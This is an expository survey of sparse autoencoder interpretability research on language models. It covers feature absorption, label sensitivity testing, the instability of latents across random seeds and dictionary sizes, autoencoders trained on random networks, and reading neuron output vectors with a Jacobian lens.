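Weak activations can be found further down the sorted list, but inputs on which a latent should fire and does not are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes, and almost only on apostrophes when its activation is high. Anyone who saw only its top examples would call it the apostrophe latent, but many apostrophes do not activate it. Two other latents fire on some of these, one for words like "I'll" and "they'll" and another for words like "don't" and "won't".

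The Arabic latent has similar gaps. In a sample of random texts, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic latent fired on exactly those instances. It also does not fire on the first token of any Arabic letter that is split into two tokens, which a third latent covers. Other latents in the dictionary therefore still detect Arabic in these cases, but a person who watches only the main Arabic latent would miss them.

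This split between latents may be harmless if it follows a distinction that people can recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. Anyone who looks at both can see the split and combine them. Other gaps in what a latent detects seem arbitrary, and the paper attributes them to the training objective.

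### How absorption works

Chanin and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 represents the first letters of words, because the correct letter is always known. They gave the model prompts in which a word is followed by its first letter, and trained a simple classifier to recover that letter from the model's internal activations. For each letter, they then looked for the latent that most closely matched the classifier.

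One latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". The model could spell the word, and a classifier could detect from the model's activations that it starts with S. A different latent was active instead, one that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms.

The "short" latent also signals that the word starts with S. Its direction has a small component along the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main S latent's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the main latent would have. Removing the "short" latent changed the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the component along the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest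 of the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

The sparsity penalty explains why training would produce such an arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "short" by a direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Most S words have the activation $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{p}$, but "short" has $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, because it is also an S word. A dictionary with two latents can represent these activations in two ways.

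With *separate latents*, the decoder directions are $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. On "short", both latents have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2.

With *absorption*, the main latent keeps the direction $\mathbf{p}$, but the "short" latent's direction becomes $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. The encoder computes

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

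On "short", $f_1$ is $1-1 = 0$ and $f_2$ is 1.41. The reconstruction is $1.41\,(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2} = \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, which is still perfect. The penalty has fallen from 2 to 1.41. On every other S word, $f_1$ is 1 and $f_2$ is 0, as before.

The table also shows how often each kind of word occurs. The frequencies are unrealistic for "short", but they match those in a simulation by Chanin and colleagues.

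| Input | Share of inputs | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Other words that start with S | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Absorption lowers the average penalty by about 10% without reducing accuracy, so training favours it. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour it too, because "short" now needs one latent instead of two. The main latent's sensitivity to S words has dropped from 100% to 80%, but its specificity is still 100%, and all its top examples are still words that start with S.

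This works because "short" never occurs without an initial S. If $\mathbf{c}$ sometimes appeared alone, a latent that always adds some $\mathbf{p}$ would reconstruct those inputs badly. In the simulation, an autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When Chanin and colleagues changed one feature so that it occurred only when another did, the autoencoder learned the absorbed arrangement for that pair and still recovered the other two features as before.

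Many concepts are related in this way. For example, every case of insurance fraud is a case of deception. If a dictionary had a latent for each, the "deception" latent could fail to activate on insurance fraud, and switching it off would leave the model's knowledge of insurance fraud in place. Nobody has shown this for deception, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption of first letters in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary helped only partly, and no autoencoder did as well as the simple classifier. Autoencoders that used few latents at a time tended to have letter latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those that used many tended to have the reverse.

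Inspecting the decoder does not reveal the gap either. In the two-latent example, the main latent's decoder direction is exactly "starts with S". The exception for "short" is in the encoder row, which is one reason a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ as much as Nanda found. An auditor who suspects absorption can check whether any of the more specific concepts that a label covers has its own latent.

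### Testing labels on relevant text

First letters are convenient to test because anyone can list the words that should activate the latent. For a label like "brain sciences", someone first has to find suitable texts. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of this kind, on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It fired strongly on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and was the most active latent on each. This was an easy check because those sentences are about as central to the concept as any text could be.

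Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, reports a harder test of the same four latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short passages and rated from 0 to 10 how relevant each latent's label was to each one. The researchers then checked whether each latent fired anywhere in the passages that scored 9 or 10 for its label. They found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to draw a conclusion about that latent. The other three latents did not fire on most of their relevant passages.

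The missed passages were clearly on topic. The brain sciences latent did not respond to a description of how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing back, the transport latent did not respond to a question about tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attraction latent did not respond to a passage about Angkor Wat. All three latents were still among the most responsive 10% in the dictionary, but others responded more often. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every attraction passage that scored at least 9. The latent that responded most often to brain science seemed to be about experiments on people in general, so it was more sensitive but less specific.

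Other latents fire on some of the cases the original latent misses. One tends to fire near the word "brain", often where the original does not. But Anthropic could not account for every clear case by combining interpretable latents, and concluded that a latent's activations may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept". The label "brain sciences" had looked right for the strongest activations and had passed a specificity test there, but it was mostly wrong as a description of when the latent fires.

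### Testing latents without labels

The silent latents could be faulty, or their labels could be too broad. Tian and colleagues rule out the second explanation with the label-free test from the first section, in which a language model writes ten imitations of a latent's activating examples and the researchers count how many also activate it. The model works from 15 examples, ten from the top of the latent's activation range and five from elsewhere in it, with a preference for stronger activations.

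The sensitivity test covered 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about one million for Gemma 2. Most did well, but of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good score on one is a poor guide to the other.

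Ten texts are a small sample, so some of the 82 latents may have scored low by chance. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 13,000 tries, so chance can't plausibly explain the 23. A few may have failed for a technical reason, though. Eight of the interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of these the new texts began with the words that should have activated the latent, which left the model no earlier context.

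To check whether the language model had written bad imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people several texts that activate a latent and one further text, without telling them where it came from. They used only latents that had scored well for interpretability.

| Further text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A generated text that failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples; one text unrelated |
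| A real text that activates the latent | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| A generated text for a different latent | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

People could therefore hardly tell the failures from the successes. This rules out poor imitation as the main explanation, but the latents aren't necessarily arbitrary, since they might respond to something readers don't notice, such as a particular sentence structure just before the highlighted word. Either way, a label that a person writes after reading the examples will cover texts on which the latent does not activate.

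Most latents do well on this test, but the three that Anthropic tested did badly on a different one. A text that closely imitates 15 examples is much more similar to them than a text that merely fits a phrase like "brain sciences", because summarizing examples in a phrase makes the description more general. The models and dictionaries also differ, and three latents are a very small sample. Still, it seems likely that much of the trouble lies in the labels. This remains a problem for anyone who has to rely on a label, since someone who uses a "harmful requests" latent to search for harmful requests will encounter requests of every kind, not only ones that closely resemble its top examples.

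### Wider dictionaries and the missing latents

Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. For Gemma 2, Tian and colleagues measured averages between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. The decline also appeared in seven kinds of autoencoder, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Among dictionaries of the same size, those that used more latents at a time had higher average sensitivity.

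Absorption would produce both patterns, because a larger dictionary has more room for specific latents that activate in place of general ones, and stronger sparsity pressure favors this replacement. Tian and colleagues did not test how much of the decline absorption explains. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that a big enough dictionary will make labels reliable, even though individual latents in larger dictionaries often look more interpretable.

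These averages leave out most of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded every latent with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. They also shortened each example to about 20 tokens around the activation, and excluded a latent if more than a tenth of its shortened examples no longer activated it. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the large dictionary, 2,061 met both criteria.

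The filter was reasonable because a latent that needs a whole page of context won't activate on a short imitation, even if it is perfectly reliable. But the latents that pass are simpler than average and depend mostly on nearby words, which also makes them easier to imitate. The filter therefore probably overstates sensitivity for the dictionary as a whole. In 112 smaller autoencoders, average measured sensitivity was 0.83 before filtering and 0.98 after. The true average for all latents may lie between these figures, because the lower one also counts failures caused only by the shortening.

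The effect of excluding rare latents is harder to assess. Among the remaining latents, sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a latent fires (−0.06), which gives no reason to expect rare latents to be much more or less sensitive. But rare latents may matter most for safety, since text about a model plotting against its users is presumably rare in the corpus.

The filter also removed more latents from larger dictionaries, 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. If the removed latents are less sensitive than those kept, sensitivity declines with width more steeply than the published results show. Tian and colleagues found the same downward trend with stricter and looser cutoffs, and after adjusting for how often latents fire, so sensitivity does seem to decline with width, though the size of the decline is uncertain.

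## Dictionaries retrained on the same data, and on untrained networks

Absorption and missed cases are faults in particular latents. A more basic doubt is whether a second dictionary trained on the same activations would contain the same latents. Correlations between mental tests did not determine the axes, so Thurstone had to choose them by a preference of his own. In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty makes this choice by favoring some rotations over others, but the axes it favors may not be the ones the model uses.

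### When sparsity finds the true axes

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give conditions under which one such rule, varimax, does pick the right axes. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent, standardised factors stay independent after any rotation. If the factors are normally distributed, then nothing in the data can favour one set of axes.

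Suppose instead that each of two independent factors is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Almost every input with an active factor has the factor scores (1, 0) or (0, 1). A 45-degree clockwise rotation turns these into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so the new factors are nearly always active on the same inputs. The original and rotated factors reconstruct the data equally well, and both pairs are uncorrelated, but only the original factors are independent.

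Varimax picks up the difference through kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

Here $f$ is a factor score and $\bar f$ is its average. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the sparse factors in the example have a kurtosis of about 18. Rotating two such factors by an angle $\theta$ gives new ones with a kurtosis of

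$$3+(\kappa-3)(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$$

At 45 degrees this is only 10.5. Any mixing brings the factors closer to a normal distribution, so a search for the heaviest tails ends up at the original axes.

Rohe and Zeng proved that principal components analysis followed by varimax recovers the true factors, given enough data, if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. A factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time always meets the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng therefore see Thurstone's habit of checking for many near-zero entries as an implicit test of whether the rotation was meaningful. The order and signs of the factors remain arbitrary, as Cape (2024) notes in *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction*, but this doesn't affect how they are named.

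The result gives little support to Thurstone's own factors, which correlated with one another. A sparse "verbal ability" would also require nearly all children to have the same amount of it while a few differed greatly. The result gives more support to factors found in text. Rohe and Zeng applied the method to the words in 300,000 New York Times articles. When they plotted the principal components against one another, the articles formed streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

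Most latents are also inactive on nearly every token. But varimax only turns a fixed number of axes, and a dictionary has more latents than the layer has neurons. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, relies on the same conditions and in its basic form has the same limit. Dictionary learning needs a different guarantee. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one that requires three things:

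- Every list of activations is exactly a sum of at most $k$ directions from the dictionary, each with some weight.
- No two different combinations of $k$ directions produce the same activations.
- The data include enough different combinations.

Any two dictionaries of the same size that fit such data perfectly must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. For $m$ latents with $k$ active at a time, the theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples. That is 940,800 for 16 latents with three active, and about $3.6\times10^{16}$ for 16,384 latents with only two active. Song and colleagues trained their dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens.

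Fewer examples can suffice in practice. In a small artificial test with 16 true directions and 50,000 examples, the latents of TopK autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the artificial test harder by putting 3,200 true directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (one matched three of the 3,200), although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real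 text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

So training can miss the true directions even when the data are sparse sums of independent features, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations have that form. Shi and colleagues point out that a recognisable label is no evidence that the activations meet the conditions of such a theorem.

### Blue triangles

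The conditions can fail for reasons other than chance or too little data. In Lewis Smith's example, a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Suppose a later layer also reads colour and shape independently. If the directions for "blue" and "triangle" have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for describing a blue triangle is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a single "blue triangle" latent.

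Adding a latent for each of the other eight combinations reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way, if the dictionary has room. The penalty favours combining colour and shape even when they are completely independent in the data. Limiting the number of active latents has the same effect, because the combined dictionary needs one active latent per object instead of two.

Retraining the dictionary would not reveal the problem. With one latent active at a time, the nine combined directions satisfy the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, so every perfect training run would recover them. Each run would have a "blue triangle" latent that fires on all blue triangles and nothing else. Its label would have perfect specificity and sensitivity, although the model has no separate use for blue triangles. Agreement between training runs therefore does not show that a latent is one of the model's own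 units. But if two runs produce different dictionaries, at most one of them can be the complete list of the model's features.

### The same data with a new random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much two dictionaries differ when only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, changes. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

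An algorithm then paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. It did this once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

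Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 can be about 45 degrees apart, which was enough to turn "general ability" into "verbal ability" in the four-test example. A similarity of 0.7 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The similarities formed two distinct groups, one high and one low, so the results do not depend much on the exact cutoff.

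Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries had less in common, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many minima where training can settle.

Latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better-scoring labels on average, but many unshared latents had good labels too. One unshared latent had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.87 out of 1, but the latent's similarity to its partner was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it is not typical. It shows that a person could read a latent's examples, write an accurate label that passes a test on new texts, and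 then find no similar latent after retraining.

### How much better training helps

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained seven kinds of autoencoder on another layer of Pythia-160M and, for each kind, kept the settings that gave the most consistent results across three seeds. TopK did best, with an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents.

This average is not directly comparable with 42%, because it would also be 0.80 if a third of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity just under 0.7. The dictionaries Song and colleagues used were also half the size of those in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, which would raise the agreement. But Song and colleagues also report that 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so careful training does seem to help. The two papers' results differ on which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK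 less consistent than autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, at least on GPT-2.

Consistency depended heavily on how often a latent fires:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A high average can therefore hide poor results for rare latents, which include many that people would look for in a safety audit.

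Latents with similar directions also tended to get similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model label each latent in a sample of pairs and rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. So when a latent does not recur in a retrained dictionary, usually no latent there has a similar label.

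A latent that differs between training runs may still be accurate. In one of the artificial tests, Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 true directions. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the similarity between two training runs was only 0.77. Each run had twice as many latents as it needed, so it could represent the same feature in several equally good ways.

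### What changes with dictionary size

Researchers choose the number of latents, much as Tom Swift chose how many factors to keep. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only add detail or also describe the activations differently. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

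Adding a latent to the smaller dictionary sometimes reduced its reconstruction error, which means the latent contributed something that was missing. In other cases the error rose because the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing, and the reconstruction then included it twice. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest dictionary, including one for "make sure". The absence of a latent from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature.

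Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue triangle" latent would. To take such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 entries of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. Some of the results were:

| Latent | Parts |
|---|---|
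| Albert Einstein | fame, science, outer space, electricity, German, an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland, playing sport, leagues, an initial R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a similarly sized dictionary trained directly on the model.

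This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not basic. It doesn't show that their parts are basic, because the second autoencoder is also trained to find a sparse description and could form combinations of its own. That autoencoder also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The label "Albert Einstein" still fairly describes what activates the latent, but the decomposition undermines the further claim that the model has one indivisible Einstein feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

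### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

All these dictionaries at least describe a model that has learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models that had not. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
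- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input;
- a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. A test without marked tokens gave similar results, so the flaw Chen found in fuzzing cannot fully explain them.

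A random network can produce latents with accurate labels because it still gives the same token similar activations each time. Suppose that the network's input is a sparse sum of features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\mathbf{z}$ lists their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, and an autoencoder may recover it. A real network also applies nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these could preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure. The control breaks the connection between a token and its embedding, so it leaves nothing consistent to label.

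A latent in an untrained model might fire only on the word "dog". Its top examples would all contain "dog", and the label "dog" would be correct, even though the model had learned nothing. A good label score is therefore weak evidence of learning, much as coherent examples in the BERT experiment were weak evidence for a particular direction.

Some measures do separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. In the trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there responded to more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Spread is only a rough sign of abstraction, because the control's meaningless latents also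 had high entropy.

Label scores can also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues found lower scores for the random versions of their smallest models. Other researchers, experimenting with chess games, found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are harder to find in the raw input than the word "dog" is. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models, and claim only that average label scores cannot show it.

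### Random directions inside the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They used one layer of Gemma 2 and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They tested both reconstruction and editing. In the editing test, they replaced the activations of some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model's output then placed Paris in Japan while still associating it with French.

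| Version | Variance explained (one design) | Editing score (another design) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder rows fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Labels for the second version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. A language model wrote each label from up to 15 top examples, and another tested it on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that did not. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

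The result is weaker evidence against labels than it may seem. "Near" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random start, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. A random direction in this layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, so training could still move a latent much closer to one. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn anything, and it determines which texts activate a latent, so we can infer little from random decoder directions about whether top examples are informative.

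Label scores did drop in the version with a random encoder, which is the relevant comparison. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, when guessing would score 0.5. That is still a fair number of good labels for latents whose activating texts were chosen at random, apart from a learned threshold. Someone who searches tens of thousands of latents for a good example will find one in either kind of dictionary.

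### Features of the data and features of the model

Both random baselines suggest that autoencoders may describe patterns in the text that the activations happen to preserve, rather than the quantities the model computes with. This is possible because the autoencoder's loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activations.

Suppose ten neurons together help to compute the square of a number $x$, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations, which approximates $x^2$. As $x$ varies, the ten activations trace a curve. An autoencoder might cover this curve with latents that each represent a short stretch, such as "$x$ between 2 and 3". Each latent would have coherent top examples and an accurate label, but none would correspond to the weighted sum that the next layer uses. That sum is easy to find here because it is the only one used, but in a large model, thousands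 of such computations may share the same neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that, even without training, a suitable random layer lets a weighted sum of its activations read out any "A and B" combination of its sparse inputs. Finding a direction for "French and legal" would therefore not show that training had put it there, or that the model used it.

One reply is that a model which predicts text well must use much of the structure in text, so patterns in the data are a sensible first guess at the model's features. Another is that we can't determine what features mean from the model's weights alone. The same weights could separate harmless classes in one task and dangerous ones in another, so labeling features for safety requires looking at inputs and the activations they produce. These are good reasons to study activations, but neither shows that a particular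 latent matters to the model's computation.

Changing the latent and observing the effect is the obvious way to find out, and removing the Arabic latent did harm predictions of Arabic. But even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recount a counterexample that a few numbers can reproduce. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a direction that tracks a concept but that later layers ignore, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction that later layers read but that is normally silent. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. Now take the direction halfway between them:

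$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt2}$$

On a text with the concept, the layer's activations are $\mathbf{v}$, so the activation along $\mathbf{w}$ is 0.71. On a text without it, the layer's activations and the activation along $\mathbf{w}$ are both zero. The top examples for $\mathbf{w}$ therefore all contain the concept. Copying the activation of 0.71 into the second text adds $0.71\,\mathbf{w} = 0.5\,\mathbf{u}+0.5\,\mathbf{v}$. The $0.5\,\mathbf{u}$ changes the output, although the model never uses $\mathbf{u}$ for this concept without this intervention. The examples and the experiment would both support the label, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally uses $\mathbf{w}$ to handle the concept.

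Some newer methods give the training procedure more information about the computation. A transcoder learns to predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. Others split up the weights directly. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a sparse description of a computation can still combine colour with shape.

### What an unstable latent's label is good for

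A latent can be a reliable detector even if retraining the dictionary would not reproduce it. Jedryszek and Crook studied latents in the protein model Boltz-1 and measured each one's stability as its average similarity to its partners in two other dictionaries. Five latents with specific biological labels had stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41. Four of these responded to places where proteins bind zinc, and biologists' annotations supported the labels. The fifth responded to the amino acid histidine within a three-part pattern called the HRD motif. It fired on 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, and in the proteins that contained one, it fired only on the motif's histidine.

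Stability still helped find latents that passed the odd-one-out test. Of the 17 latents with a stability of at least 0.5, nine passed, compared with 17 of all 141. But discarding every latent below that level would have removed seven of the ten passing latents that fired on an amino acid only in particular contexts. A simpler filter, which checked whether a latent fired mainly on one amino acid, found more of the passing latents and needed no retraining.

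The label of an unstable latent thus applies only to the dictionary it came from. Anyone who keeps that dictionary can use the latent to search for zinc-binding sites or Supreme Court citations, once they have measured how often it is wrong and how much it misses. They can also treat the label as a hypothesis about the data and test it by other means. But they cannot count such latents to find out how many concepts a model has, and they have no reason to expect a monitor built on one to work with another dictionary trained on the same model.

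## Language-model neurons described by what they do as well as what fires them

A model's own neurons don't have the retraining problem, because they are the same for everyone who studies that model. Researchers moved away from neurons mainly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and because labels such as those GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons predicted their activations badly. Both complaints are about what makes a neuron fire. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and studied how a neuron's firing affects the rest of the model. Some now argue that a neuron's strong activations deserve more trust than the earlier cases suggest.

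### What a neuron writes

These neurons are in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In Llama, Qwen and many other current models, a neuron has two lists of input weights, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$, and one fixed output vector, $\mathbf{w}$. It computes an activation $a$ and adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream $\mathbf{r}$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\times(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad \mathbf{r}\leftarrow\mathbf{r}+a\,\mathbf{w}$$

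Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The first weighted sum therefore acts as a gate, and the second determines the sign when the gate is open:

| $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ | $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ | Activation | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | open |
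| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | open |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | closed |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | closed |

A neuron can push the residual stream strongly along $\mathbf{w}$ or in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these its two poles and describes them separately. The usual labelling routine sorts examples from the highest activation down, so it covers only the positive pole.

Shone and Dunlap describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of $-\mathbf{w}$, and a list of its highest activations would leave out every case in which it adds "John".

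Neuron 2760 already had an automatic label, which does not mention John. The label comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned a small language model to describe when each neuron in the model discussed here activates. The paper found the descriptions about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. Password crackers and evangelists have so little in common that someone who read only the activating texts could reasonably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has a single function on the output side.

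That job is to supply a word, though, and the two Johns have little else in common. Someone searching for neurons that deal with hacking tools would learn little from "adds John". The neuron is also near the end of the model's 32 layers, where one would expect neurons to supply words. Earlier neurons can work by influencing later ones, which is harder to sum up in a word. The output vector also doesn't show when the neuron fires. "John" is often the next word in a text about the Beatles, but only the input weights determine whether this neuron fires there.

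### Two concepts in one output vector

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, averaged over many positions in many texts. If the matrix $\bar J_\ell$ holds this average effect, then

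$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\bar J_\ell\,\mathbf{w}$$

gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer into next-token scores. The highest scores belong to the tokens that $\mathbf{w}$ promotes. For the negative pole, one reads the lowest scores instead.

Averaging can hide effects that vary between contexts. If a vector made "John" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the lens would show no effect. Anthropic also reports, in an October 2026 update, that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. An improved version of the lens groups similar activations, estimates a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

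With the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer.

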